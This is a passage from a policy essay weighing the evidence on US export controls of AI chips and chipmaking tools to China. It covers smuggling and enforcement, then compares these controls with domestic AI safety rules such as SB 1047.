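Toolmakers have a stronger complaint about lost sales than chipmakers do. China supplied 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 13 percent of Nvidia's in its 2025 financial year. A critic who objects to chip controls mainly because of lost sales should therefore also object to strict controls on tools. ITIF acknowledges the cost to toolmakers but accepts it because it believes tool controls slow China down more than chip controls do. Supporters of chip controls also defend their policy by arguing that it is effective.

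### Why nobody can settle the question

Measuring what the controls achieved would require comparing China with an otherwise identical China that could buy any chip it wanted. The available substitutes are poor. Before October 2022, ChatGPT had not been released, and Chinese developers wanted far fewer chips. Other countries did not face the same controls, but none of them combines China's engineers, subsidies and size.

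BIS has also rewritten or reversed its limits too often for researchers to study any one version of the policy. A chip bought in 2023 can stay useful for several years, so a Chinese model released in 2026 might depend on chips bought under several different sets of rules.

Both sides can therefore interpret almost any result as support for their view. If Huawei's chips improve quickly, critics say the controls spurred the improvement, and supporters say it would have been faster with access to Western factories. If Chinese developers run short of chips, supporters say the controls are working, and critics say the shortage will eventually make Huawei stronger. The critics' prediction concerns a later period and may take ten years to test.

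There is good evidence that Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, and that many of them want more American chips than they can get. There is fairly good evidence that the limits on chipmaking tools hold Huawei back, since SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet machines and was still approaching the 5-nanometre generation in 2025, when TSMC had reached 2 nanometres. There is only weak evidence that the controls have slowed the best Chinese models by any particular number of months, or that they have made China's chip industry stronger than it would otherwise have been.

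On balance, Thierer's claim that controls cannot stop China from making good AI has held up. Few supporters of the controls would dispute it, because most of them want to slow China down rather than stop it. His remark about the controls' short-term role is closer to what the two sides disagree about, and on that point the figures for computing power fit the supporters' view better.

### Leaks and enforcement

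Supporters of the controls respond to smuggling by asking for better enforcement. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened its hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang by saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut." In the same speech, he asked whether companies could handle America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" and praised risk-takers and the free market (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

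The reply is sound but limited. People evade taxes, but few conclude that the government should stop collecting them. A control that stops two-thirds of the chips it targets is still worth having if those chips matter and the cost is reasonable. Huang's admission shows that some chips get past the controls, which was never really in doubt, but not how many do or how much it would cost officials to reduce that number.

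Light-touch advocates rarely accept this reply when others use it to defend domestic AI rules. They often say that criminals will ignore a testing requirement, that developers will move abroad, and that the rule will then burden only honest companies. A supporter of SB 1047 could answer, as Scott does, that the state should catch violators. That answer would be stronger for SB 1047, since the largest American developers are much easier to find than a smuggler in Malaysia.

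An advocate who supports only the chip controls can point out that a leaky control still does some good, because each chip that fails to reach China leaves it with slightly less computing power. A safety rule, by contrast, might do very little if it covers nine dangerous models and misses the tenth, because a terrorist may need only one. But this difference applies only to some harms. A domestic rule with gaps also does some good if each developer that tests its model properly makes one more accident less likely.

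A better answer compares costs in both cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that location checks would keep another 100,000 chips a year out of China and cost the industry $200 million. That is $2,000 per chip, a small amount for something that sells for $30,000 and might help an army. If the checks stopped only 1,000 chips, the cost would be $200,000 per chip, and officials should probably spend the money on more inspectors. A supporter who would keep the controls at any cost is not really relying on evidence about their effects.

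It would be fair to judge domestic rules by the same test. Someone who accepts a licensing system with known leaks because it reduces China's computing power cannot consistently reject a testing requirement just because some developers would evade it. They would have to show that the requirement prevents too little harm to justify its burden, which could be true of some rules but not others.
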